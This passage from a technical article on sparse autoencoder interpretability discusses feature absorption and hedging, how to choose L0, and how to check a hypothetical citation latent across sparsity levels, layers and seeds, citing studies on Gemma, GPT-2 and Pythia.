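A low L0 can also damage latents through feature absorption, which can happen when one feature is a special case of another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" needs both active on that word. It can use just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder of the "short" latent and keeping the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction stays the same, and a TopK SAE can use the freed slot for another latent, which helps more when L0 is lower.

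*A is for Absorption* found this case in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but on "short" it is inactive and latent 1085 is active instead. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on words it detects, so the two contribute similar amounts of the feature.

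Ablating latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers removed the classifier's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model therefore still used the first-letter information on a word where the obvious latent did not activate.

The paper measured absorption in hundreds of SAEs by looking for such words. A word counts if the linear classifier correctly identifies its first letter, the latents for that letter are all inactive, and one other latent both contains some of the classifier's direction and has a much larger ablation effect than any other. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption became more frequent as L0 fell and as width grew. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where absorption is spread across several latents or where a latent for the letter is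 still weakly active.

L0 also affected the precision and recall of the first-letter latents. At low L0 they were usually right when active but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught more words but had more false positives. A citation latent may well change in the same way, so its firing rate can shift even if it still represents the same concept.

Feature hedging is the same mixing as in the two-feature example, but its original cause is a lack of latents. An SAE that is too narrow to give every feature its own latent can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing part of a missing feature into the latents of features correlated with it. Chanin and colleagues consider hedging nearly unavoidable in language models, which probably have more features than any SAE has latents.

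To measure hedging, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued its training for 250 million tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent, so they measured how far the old latents had moved along the directions of the new ones. For comparison, they also trained the original SAE further without new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

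At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents. Across L0 values from about 5 to 200 at a width of 8,192, very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a small width did.

That small effect is consistent with the toy models. The measure detects features that lacked a latent, and adding latents doesn't raise $k$. If two features both have latents but can't be active together often enough, the mixture remains and the measure doesn't detect it.

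| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Why it pays | It saves an active latent without harming the reconstruction | It reduces the error from a feature that has no latent of its own |
| Features involved | A general feature and a special case of it | Any correlated features |
| Effect on the weights | The general latent's encoder excludes the special case, and the special latent's decoder includes the general feature | Encoder and decoder contain the same mixture |
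| At lower L0 | More frequent | Somewhat stronger in BatchTopK SAEs |
| At greater width | More frequent | Weaker |

The last row shows why the team can't avoid both problems by changing the width. A narrower SAE would have less absorption but more hedging.

### Is there one correct L0?

The toy models have a single correct L0 because the researchers decide how many features each vector contains. JumpReLU SAEs trained on the larger toy model stayed near its true L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. For a language model, there are several reasons to expect a range of correct L0 values instead.

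The correct L0 depends partly on the SAE's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. Such an SAE should learn the 25 most frequent features, which have a true L0 of 7.6, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near 7.6 instead of at 11. An L0 that suits 16,384 latents may therefore be too low for 131,072.

Latents within one SAE may also need different L0 values. At layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs. Heavy mixing should spread the projections widely around zero, which they found at L0 values of 10 and 2,000. The spread was narrower at 200 and narrowest at 750, where a second group of strong projections also appeared. They suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others.

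The number of features also varies from token to token. In the two-feature example, if $f_1$ never occurs alone, a token contains only 0.5 features on average, yet a limit of one active latent causes mixing. By the second theorem, a TopK SAE benefits from mixing whenever some tokens have more than $k$ features, even if $k$ equals the true average. BatchTopK can give those tokens extra latents and use fewer on tokens with fewer features, which may be why it recovered the exact features in the toy models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to carry over to TopK but didn't test this, and TopK may well be worse.

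The best L0 also depends on the concept. *A is for Absorption* tested Gemma Scope SAEs on the same Gemma 2 2B model and found that single latents identified first letters best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. The later work's figure was around 200, but it used more varied tasks, groups of 16 latents and mostly BatchTopK SAEs, so both results can be right. The earlier paper also warned against reading an optimal L0 from its curves, because individual letters differed.

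Layer may matter too, although width, architecture and task could each explain part of the difference between these results. Agreement between seeds doesn't settle the question, since Song and colleagues saw their highest agreement at the lowest $k$ they tried. There is strong evidence that an L0 can be too low, but only weak evidence for a single best value in a real model. A claim about latent 4,112 should therefore hold over a range of L0 values, including some well above 32.

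### Training for several sizes or budgets at once

Some SAE designs are meant to make the choice of settings matter less. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct its input from its early latents alone, so an early, general latent for words starting with S would worsen that reconstruction if it stopped responding to "short". In a toy model by Bussmann and colleagues, the general latents of a Matryoshka SAE stayed active alongside more specific ones, whereas those of a standard SAE turned off. On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones and slightly worse reconstruction.

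But the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE behave like narrow SAEs, so hedging affects them more. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of these levels in the loss so that the positive mixing from hedging would partly cancel the negative mixing that absorption causes in the encoder. They trained SAEs with five levels and ten seeds per setting on layer 12 of Gemma. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and feature splitting over both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary SAE. Some hedging and absorption remained, and one weight per level can't balance them for every latent.

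Matryoshka SAEs also vary the number of available latents, while all levels in these experiments share one $k$. They make absorption less of a concern at a given L0 but don't replace training at other L0 values.

HierarchicalTopK comes closer to that, because it trains one dictionary to reconstruct the activations at several values of $k$, which lets users choose the sparsity after training. But the decoder directions are the same at every $k$, which weakens it as a test of latent 4,112. The latent matches itself automatically, and only its activity and causal effect can differ. Including lower values of $k$ in the loss may also encourage mixing that affects the higher ones.

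### A sparsity sweep for latent 4,112

The team can test its latent by training separate SAEs.

1. Choose values of $k$ on both sides of the original, for example 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing an L0 from 20 to 200, and the top value here goes past the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ levelled off on Gemma. For designs with a sparsity penalty, try several coefficients and report the L0 measured on held-out text.
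2. Keep everything else fixed, as in the seed test. Start every SAE from random weights, because an SAE that begins at a low L0 may keep its mixed latents.
3. Train several seeds at each $k$, including 32. Without them, the team can't tell whether a latent disappeared because of the new $k$ or would have disappeared with a new seed anyway.
4. Compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for every SAE. If it rises steeply below some $k$, treat the results below that point with caution.
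5. Collect held-out text with labelled citations and similar text without them, such as addresses and page references. Use the same text for every SAE.

At each $k$, the team then looks for the latent whose direction is closest to that of latent 4,112. It also looks for the latents that best separate citations from other text, which may be different, using sparse probing with one latent, then two, then five if it chooses.

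For the direction, the team should report the cosine with the original latent at each $k$. If the cosine falls steadily from 0.97 to 0.75 as $k$ changes, mixing may be increasing, and a count of matches above 0.7 would not show this decline. To find out what is being mixed in, the team can check which other latents or concepts the difference between the two directions resembles.

A latent's firing set is the set of tokens on which it is active. The team can compute the firing set's precision and recall on the labelled citations, and the share of one latent's firing set that falls inside another's. Some loss of recall at low $k$ is normal, and it matters more whether other latents cover the missing tokens.

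To measure the causal effect, the team ablates the latent on citation tokens and records how much the probability of the correct next token falls. It does the same with control latents that are active about as often, and with groups of latents if one is no longer enough. Steering needs a separate test at each $k$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that steering with a mixed latent pushes the model toward combinations of features that did not occur in training, and that this explains some of the disappointing results with SAE steering.

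Suppose the test text contains 1,000 citation tokens. At $k = 64$ one latent is active on 920 of them, and at $k = 32$ latent 4,112 is active on 900. At $k = 16$ the closest latent is active on 500, all of them citations of the Supreme Court, and two others are active on 250 citations of federal appeals courts and 150 of state courts, respectively. The three together are still active on 900, and ablating all of them has about the same effect as ablating latent 4,112 did, so this is gradual splitting. The claim that the model represents legal citations still holds, but the claim that a single latent detects them holds only for the larger values of $k$.

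Sparse probing gives a simple numerical test for splitting. *A is for Absorption* counts a split when adding one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one of its examples, separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L worked much better together than either did alone. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same cutoff but also requires an F1 score above 0.4 to count a latent as representing the letter. This minimum is useful because two poor latents can improve on one without capturing the concept.

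With absorption, by contrast, the main latent might still cover 850 citations but miss nearly all that mention one famous case. To check for this, the team trains a linear classifier for citations on the raw activations and finds tokens that the classifier labels correctly but on which the citation latents are inactive. It then ablates the other active latents on those tokens one at a time. If ablating one has a large effect, and that effect vanishes when the team removes the classifier's direction from the latent, that latent has absorbed the citation feature.

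If the finding exists only at $k = 32$, no latent at $k = 16$ or $k = 64$ will point in a similar direction, the best small group of latents will catch few citations, and ablating that group will have no more effect than ablating the controls. The gap between 16 and 64 is large, so the team should also try 24 and 48 before concluding that the finding is specific to $k = 32$. If the team trains with five new seeds at each value and finds a match in all five runs at 32 but in none at 24 or 48, that is enough to show that the latent is more likely to reappear at 32 than at nearby values. If the linear classifier still finds citations in the raw activations, the model may well represent them, and the team should mention $k = 32$ whenever it describes the latent.

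## Repeat the analysis at other layers

A match for latent 4,112 with new seeds and other values of $k$ shows that SAEs reliably learn it from the layer 12 activations. Training an SAE at layer 13 is a poor substitute for repeating the analysis with a new seed. The model may represent citations at one layer and not at another, so a missing match at layer 13 doesn't refute the claim. A match may also provide very little evidence, because neighbouring layers share much of their activation vectors.

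The residual stream after the next layer is the old vector plus an update,

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + u_{\ell+1},$$

where $u_{\ell+1}$ is everything that the layer's attention block and MLP add. Along any direction $d$, this means

$$d \cdot x_{\ell+1} = d \cdot x_\ell + d \cdot u_{\ell+1}.$$

If the layer writes nothing along $d$, that component is unchanged at every token. The SAE training loss then favors learning a latent for it nearly as much at layer $\ell+1$ as at layer $\ell$.

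Some agreement between SAEs at neighbouring layers is almost guaranteed, because the vectors they are trained on are similar. If each layer's update were half as long as the current vector and at right angles to it, adjacent vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.89, vectors five layers apart 0.57, and vectors ten layers apart 0.33. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2025) measured the real similarities on 10 million tokens in Pythia models of several sizes. It first subtracted each layer's average vector, because a large shared average would make any two layers look alike. Adjacent layers were relatively similar, and more so in larger models.

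This applies only to SAEs on the residual stream. An MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds, which is not carried over to the next MLP's output. SAEs on two MLP outputs are therefore less likely to match automatically.

### What result would be informative?

A layer comparison is a stronger test when the team predicts how the result should change with depth. For example, before the first layer, the vector for "U.S." in the legal citation "410 U.S. 113" is the same as for "U.S." in a news story, apart from any information about position, so a classifier should do no better than chance at telling the two apart. Its accuracy should rise once an attention block has brought in information from the preceding "410". It may fall again near the end of the model, where the model uses the vector to predict the next token.

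If the team compares citations with ordinary prose, a classifier can succeed before the first layer by recognising words that are common in citations. The curve would then be high from the start and would not show where the model recognises a citation. Comparing "U.S." inside citations with "U.S." elsewhere avoids this problem. A latent that detects the word "U.S." wherever it appears is a useful control, since it should do well at the earliest layers and gain little from context.

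Researchers should also specify which results would count against the prediction. If the classifier is already accurate before any attention block, something other than context separates the two groups of texts. If its accuracy never rises above chance, the model probably doesn't represent the distinction in a form that a linear classifier can detect, and latent 4,112 must be responding to something else.

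### Matching latents by their weights

Classifiers show at which layers a concept is readable, but not whether the same latent represents it from layer to layer. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, tried to determine this using only the SAEs' weights. They took one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and looked for the one-to-one pairing of latents between two layers that minimizes the total squared distance between the weights of paired latents.

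Activation vectors tend to get longer with depth, and the learned thresholds of the JumpReLU latents grow with them. Balagansky and colleagues therefore fold each threshold $\theta_i$ into the weights. They divide the latent's encoder direction and bias by $\theta_i$, multiply its decoder direction by $\theta_i$, and set the threshold itself to 1, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For the decoder, the assignment $\pi$ then minimises

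$$\sum_i \big\|\theta_i d_i - \theta'_{\pi(i)} d'_{\pi(i)}\big\|^2 .$$

If all decoder directions have length one, expanding the square gives $\theta_i^2 + \theta'^2_{\pi(i)} - 2\,\theta_i\theta'_{\pi(i)} C_{i,\pi(i)}$. The squared thresholds have the same sum under every assignment, so the procedure maximises the sum of the cosines, each weighted by the product of its two thresholds. Without folding, it would maximise the unweighted sum. The study used encoder and decoder weights together, but in a comparison of layers 19 and 20, the decoder alone did about as well, while the encoder alone did poorly.

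To judge the matches, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini both latents' descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents, and had it rate each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Folding improved the ratings. When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning.

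Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity for the failure in early layers. Their SAEs at layers 2, 3 and 4 had L0 values of 141, 59 and 125, and choosing SAEs with more similar values noticeably improved the matching. In a separate test at layers 20 and 21, the matched latents approximated the next layer's activations best at an L0 of about 70. Above 100, there were too many active latents to match accurately.

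Uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the SAEs at layers 5 to 9 all had L0 values between 68 and 73. Another suggested explanation is that early latents respond to several unrelated things, which makes their descriptions hard to compare. SAEs at early layers may also be less reproducible, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds there than in the middle layers.

The researchers also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the activations with one layer's SAE, reordered the code according to the matching, and decoded it with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this made the language model's predictions only slightly worse. A simpler way to skip a layer is to pass on the first SAE's reconstruction without any matching. The matched version did worse than this in early layers and caught up only in later ones. Most of its success may therefore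 come from how little one layer changes the residual stream, so the result is not strong evidence that matched latents have the same role.

Chaining matches between adjacent layers was less reliable than matching two layers directly. The chained matches were adequate for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but diverged from the direct matches as the layers got farther apart. This is expected, because matching isn't transitive.

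### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

All of these matches may be partly due to the random seed that every SAE in Gemma Scope shares. Paulo and Belrose say that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues are "likely dependent" on the shared seed, both in their January 2025 preprint and in the version published in 2026.

If SAEs of the same size share a random seed, latent 500 starts with the same weights in each of them. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so latent 500 may also end up with similar weights in their SAEs after training. Those SAEs would then agree more than two independent runs would, and the extra agreement would come from the shared starting weights rather than from a feature that persists across layers.

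One result in *Mechanistic Permutability* limits how strong this effect can be. Before matching any latents, the paper compared each one with the latent that has the same index at the next layer. Their weights differed a lot on average, so most latents can't have stayed close to a shared starting point, though a minority could have.

Anyone with the matched pairs can check this more directly by counting the pairs whose latents have the same number in both SAEs. A random assignment produces one such pair on average, however many latents there are. Hundreds would clearly suggest that the shared seed matters. A count near one would greatly weaken the concern, since the starting weights only favour pairs with the same number.

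The team could measure the effect of a shared seed by training a few more SAEs. It would need two at layer 12 with different seeds and two at layer 13, one of them with the same seed as the first SAE at layer 12. Suppose the two SAEs at layer 12 share 60% of their latents, while SAEs at layers 12 and 13 share 55% with different seeds and 80% with the same seed. The shared seed would then account for 25 percentage points of the 80%. With different seeds, moving to the next layer would lower the overlap by only 5 points, from 60% to 55%, so most of the unmatched latents would reflect the instability of SAE training rather than a change in the model between layers.

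The same doubt applies to later work that uses Gemma Scope. Balagansky and colleagues also show results for Llama 3.1 8B, but these resolve the doubt only if the SAEs for that model started from different weights. Researchers should look up the seed in the training configuration, or ask the developers, before treating the SAEs in any public collection as independent.

### Following latents by their activity

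*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells et al., 2024) correlates the activations of latents in adjacent layers instead of comparing their weights. It connects the most similar latents in a graph, then groups them into communities. This requires running the model on text, but it tests the claim more directly. A shared seed can make two SAEs more likely to learn the same latent, but it can't by itself make two latents active on the same tokens.

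They found it fairly common for a latent to recur at the next layer, probably because its direction passes unchanged through the residual stream. According to the paper's abstract, other latents behaved roughly like logical combinations of earlier ones, and some became more specialised with depth. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a post about the same research, gives the example of a layer 2 latent that is active on the word "evidence" in many contexts. At later layers, separate latents cover the word in contexts that don't overlap.

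The change from one general latent at layer 2 to several specific ones later could come from the model drawing finer distinctions as it processes the text. It could also come from the SAEs, which can split a general latent into specific ones at a single layer when the sparsity or width changes. To attribute the specialisation to the model, researchers would have to show that the same pattern appears in SAEs with other seeds and sparsity levels.

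Some relations between latents may persist across layers even when individual latents don't. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) visualises latents and their descriptions from 26 residual-stream layers. A search for "fox" consistently led to Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. This observation is exploratory and concerns selected concepts, so it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for showing that relations persist.

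### Finding where a latent comes from

A match at the previous layer doesn't show whether the layer in between affected the feature. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) also compare a latent with SAEs trained on the outputs of the layer's attention block and MLP. They find the latent with the most similar decoder direction in each of these SAEs and in the SAE on the previous residual stream. The combination of similarities suggests where the feature came from.

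| Similarity to the previous residual stream | Similarity to the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature passed through from the previous layer |
| High | High | The feature existed before, and the layer modified it |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | No single earlier latent accounts for it |

What counts as a high or low cosine similarity differs between layers. For scale, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. A latent that combines several earlier ones could end up in the last row, so "no single earlier latent" doesn't mean the feature has no earlier source. Repeating the comparison layer by layer produces a flow graph that follows a latent through the model.

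The researchers used Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream and MLPs. They trained their own on the attention outputs because Gemma Scope's attention SAEs work on vectors of a different size, so their directions can't be compared with the others. They took 250 samples from each of four datasets, picked five tokens from each sample, and recorded which of a latent's predecessors were active at the same time. The similarity of two latents' directions was a good predictor of whether they were active together.

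The origins of latents changed with depth. Up to about layer 5, many latents had no active predecessor or only one in the residual stream. The mix was fairly stable from layer 6 to 15. From layer 16 onwards, more latents came from the previous residual stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from an MLP alone. The last third of the model therefore seems to create fewer new features. The SAEs share a seed, which could inflate the number of latents that appear to pass through unchanged, though it is less obvious why this effect would be larger at late layers than at early ones.

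In a causal test at layers 6, 12 and 18, Laptev and colleagues subtracted the contribution of a latent's closest predecessor and checked whether the latent switched off. This worked considerably better than subtracting the contribution of a predecessor chosen at random from the five closest. When the predecessor is in the residual stream, some of this effect occurs because the layer adds its output to the old vector to produce the new one. A direction subtracted from the old vector is therefore also removed from the new one, unless the layer restores it, and a latent with a similar direction becomes less active. The test confirms that the two features are linked, but it is weaker evidence that the layer uses one to compute the other.

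To suppress text about advanced physics, the researchers started from ten latents and used the flow graphs to find related ones at other layers. Intervening at several layers worked better than steering with the initial latents alone, but part of the advantage might come from changing more latents rather than from finding the right connections.

For latent 4,112, this method can test a more specific prediction than that citations appear in the middle of the model. If an attention block moves information about "410" to "U.S." and an MLP combines the two, then at some layer the citation latent should closely resemble a latent in the MLP output but none in the previous layer's residual stream. At later layers, the residual stream should mostly carry the latent forward.

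### One SAE for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoided matching latents between layers by training a single SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer. This multi-layer SAE treats the vector at each layer as a separate training example. Latent 500 is therefore the same at layer 3 and layer 9, with the same directions and the same seed. Training it takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same number of tokens.

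For a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. The researchers had expected a latent to stay active after it switched on, since the residual stream preserves information from layer to layer.

To measure this, they treat a latent's activity on a token as a distribution over layers. If latent $j$ has activation $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then layer $\ell$ has probability

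$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The variance of $L$ is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads across more layers. Suppose a latent switches on at layer 4 of a 12-layer model and stays equally active through layer 12 on every token. Its variance is 6.7, both on each token and over all tokens together. A second latent is active only at layer 4 on half of its tokens and only at layer 12 on the rest. Its variance is zero on each token but 16 over all tokens together.

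The latents in the experiment were much more like the second case. For a single token, a latent's variance was roughly 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. The variance over all tokens was large, at 54 to 88% of the variance for all latents combined. Single latents are therefore active at several layers, but rarely on the same token.

A possible reason is that the model represents the same information in different coordinates at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a set of learned transformations that bring each layer's vectors closer to the final layer's coordinates. Activity on single tokens became somewhat more spread out across layers, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

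The growing length of the vectors may also contribute. In the earlier example, where each update is half as long as the vector, the squared length grows by 25% per layer. After five layers, a component that later layers leave unchanged would have about a third of its original share of the squared length. The SAEs in the main experiments allowed 32 active latents per vector, so the component's latent could easily fall outside the 32 largest even though the information is still in the vector.

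This result and the finding that features persist for about five layers could both be true if a feature persists for several layers while its relative strength changes. The two studies measured different things. Balagansky and colleagues compared the general meaning of latents in separate SAEs, ignoring how strongly each was active on a particular token. They also used SAEs with a shared seed, and the multi-layer study's detailed results come mostly from Pythia models.

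Multi-layer SAEs are useful for the team because a latent keeps its identity across layers. But if latent 500 stops being active at layer 9, the concept may have moved to another latent, so the team still has to check with a classifier. The SAE's reconstructions also lose information, especially for Gemma 2 2B, where inserting the SAE raised the prediction loss by 1.48, compared with 0.35 to 0.76 for most of the others.

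### A case with two layers: answerability

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, show how checking a second layer can change how a result is interpreted. They looked for latents that indicate whether a language model can answer a question from the information it has. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31. The layer numbers fit the 9-billion-parameter version, which has 42 layers, so the SAEs are roughly halfway and three quarters of the way through the model.

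The researchers searched for good latents with 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions about them, half of which the passage doesn't answer. They recorded each latent's activity on the last token, fitted a simple classifier to one latent at a time, and kept those that did best in cross-validation. They then applied these classifiers unchanged to four other kinds of question:

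- further questions in the style of SQuAD (the IDK dataset)
- yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ)
- equations, some of which contain an undefined variable
- questions about the age of a person who is either a celebrity or has an invented name

At layer 31, the best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. Several latents also did well on the equations, and a few did well on IDK and the celebrities, but they did badly on BoolQ. At layer 20, the latents the SQuAD search selected generally transferred worse. They were much less accurate on the equations, and nearly all failed on the celebrities.

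Heindrich and colleagues then repeated the search separately on each dataset. Layer 20 did have good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but they weren't the ones that the SQuAD search had found. On every dataset, at least one latent was more than 80% accurate. Luck can't explain this even for IDK, which has only 484 questions, because the best of 131,000 uninformative latents would score only about 60%. The results of the SQuAD search alone therefore don't show that the model develops a general sense of answerability only after layer 20.

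The poor transfer at layer 20 was therefore at least partly a failure of the search, and the study's broader conclusion holds at both layers. A search on one dataset can miss latents that work on another. These results don't show that layer 20 has a general answerability latent. A latent that responds to famous names would do well on the celebrity questions without representing answerability, and one that detects undefined variables would do well on the equations.

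Some of the difference between the layers could also be noise from the choice of training questions. When the researchers retrained the linear classifiers on ten random samples, accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. To claim that transfer improves with depth, they would need to test more than two layers and find differences larger than this variation.

### A layer sweep for latent 4,112

The team can first train the classifier on the raw activations at every layer, since this takes little compute, and then train SAEs at a few of those layers.

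1. Write down the predicted curve and the layers where it should rise or fall, before looking at any results.
2. Choose early, middle and late layers by relative depth. In a model with 24 layers, layers 3, 12 and 21 are at 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875. If the classifier's accuracy jumps somewhere else, add the layers on both sides of the jump.
3. Use a different seed for the SAE at each layer, so that agreement between layers can't come from a common start.
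4. Adjust for the length of the activation vectors.
5. Decide what to hold equal across layers, L0 or explained variance.
6. Measure the same things at each layer on the same text, including layers where the result is disappointing.

Relative depth can be used to compare models of different sizes, but it is only a convention. If a 24-layer model detects citations at layer 12, a 12-layer model may not detect them at layer 6. The classifier's curve is a better guide to which layers correspond.

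Vector length matters most for SAEs with a sparsity penalty. If the activation vectors at layer 21 are twice as long as those at layer 12, the squared error becomes four times as large while an L1 penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ gives the penalty half as much relative weight. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't grow, so its relative weight falls to a quarter. In both cases L0 will tend to rise, and a difference in sparsity will look like a difference between layers. Scaling each layer's activations to the same average length before training removes this effect. The team should also give steering strengths as a fraction of the average length, because adding a vector of length 10 is twice as large a change, relative to the average, where the average is 40 as where it is 80.

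Holding L0 equal across layers is the better default for questions about individual latents, since L0 affects how latents mix and split. With TopK SAEs, this means using the same $k$. But 32 active latents may reconstruct one layer well and another badly, so a concept could seem to disappear at a layer because the SAE failed to capture it. For claims about what information the dictionary retains, matching explained variance gives a fairer comparison. The team can train at two values of $k$ per layer and check whether the conclusion depends on $k$. If it does, the raw-activation classifier can show whether the concept is still present.

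To look for latent 4,112 at other layers, the team should compare each layer with layer 12, using both the decoder directions and the activations on the same tokens. Suppose the classifier's accuracy is at chance up to layer 5, rises to 95% by layer 9 and stays there until layer 20. If the closest latent has a cosine similarity of 0.85 at layer 11 and 0.3 at layer 18 but is active on nearly the same citations at both layers, the concept has persisted while its direction has changed. If no latent or small group of latents at layer 18 is active on citations, the classifier's accuracy there shows that the model still represents citations and the SAE has missed them.

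The paper should list every layer the team tried. If each of 24 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 71%. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but the best of many layers will still look better than it should. If the team chose layer 12 because it had the highest score, it should measure that score again on new text.

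## Plan runs that vary layer, sparsity and seed together

So far the team has changed the seed, the sparsity level and the layer one at a time. That is enough only if the effect of each doesn't depend on the other two. If the share of latents that two seeds have in common depends on $k$ and on the layer, a seed test at layer 12 with $k = 32$ is weak evidence about layer 20 with $k = 128$. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, and studies of seed agreement have found some large ones.

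### Agreement by sparsity and architecture

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five SAE designs at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary for several values of $k$.

| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
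| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 more than doubled the share of unstable latents in TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents gives training fewer ways to differ between seeds. But in JumpReLU SAEs the share hardly changed over a wider range of L0. At an explained variance of 0.902, the TopK SAE had three times as many unstable latents as the JumpReLU SAE. The finding that lower L0 gives more agreement between seeds therefore applies mainly to TopK SAEs.

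Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in TopK SAEs on an MLP of Pythia 160M, where a larger $k$ reduced the overlap between seeds. On GPT-2, they also found more overlap with Gated SAEs than with TopK SAEs. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

The ranking of designs also depends on whether a study compares decoder directions or activations. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained six existing designs and one of their own on two language models and two image models. Among the existing designs, MP-SAE agreed well across seeds in its decoder directions but much less well in its activations. ReLU and TopK did better on activations and worse on directions. Their own method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a small optimisation problem solved for each input. It had the highest average agreement on both measures, though it led the best existing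 design on directions by only 1.9%. It also takes more compute to train.

Agreement between seeds can collapse at a very high $k$. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using three seeds at each of three values of $k$. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in the SAEs from both other seeds, and as live if it activated at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

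| $k$ | Live latents | Stable latents, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

The last row seems to show a different problem from the gradual decline above it. Pythia 70M's residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents per token is half the number of dimensions. Only about 1,750 latents were live, so the average live latent was active on roughly 15% of tokens, compared with 0.8% at $k = 64$. Dead latents explain only part of the collapse, since just 16% of the live ones were stable.

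The effect of $k$ also depends on training length. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the share of stable latents rose steeply during training, while at $k = 256$ it stayed near zero up to a billion tokens. Researchers who stopped training after 50 million tokens would have found few stable latents at any $k$ and might have concluded that sparsity hardly matters.

### Agreement by layer and width

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs at three layers and three widths on each of three models. Each cell below gives the unstable share and then the stable share, in percent.

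| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9 / 33.9 | 16.1 / 35.6 | 8.8 / 38.7 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0 / 44.7 | 6.6 / 44.0 | 5.1 / 43.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1 / 48.4 | 3.5 / 47.0 | 4.0 / 43.3 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6 / 42.1 | 10.9 / 55.8 | 4.9 / 63.4 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2 / 51.3 | 9.6 / 56.9 | 46.8 / 31.6 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 6.4 / 46.1 | 7.7 / 52.7 | 11.4 / 45.6 |
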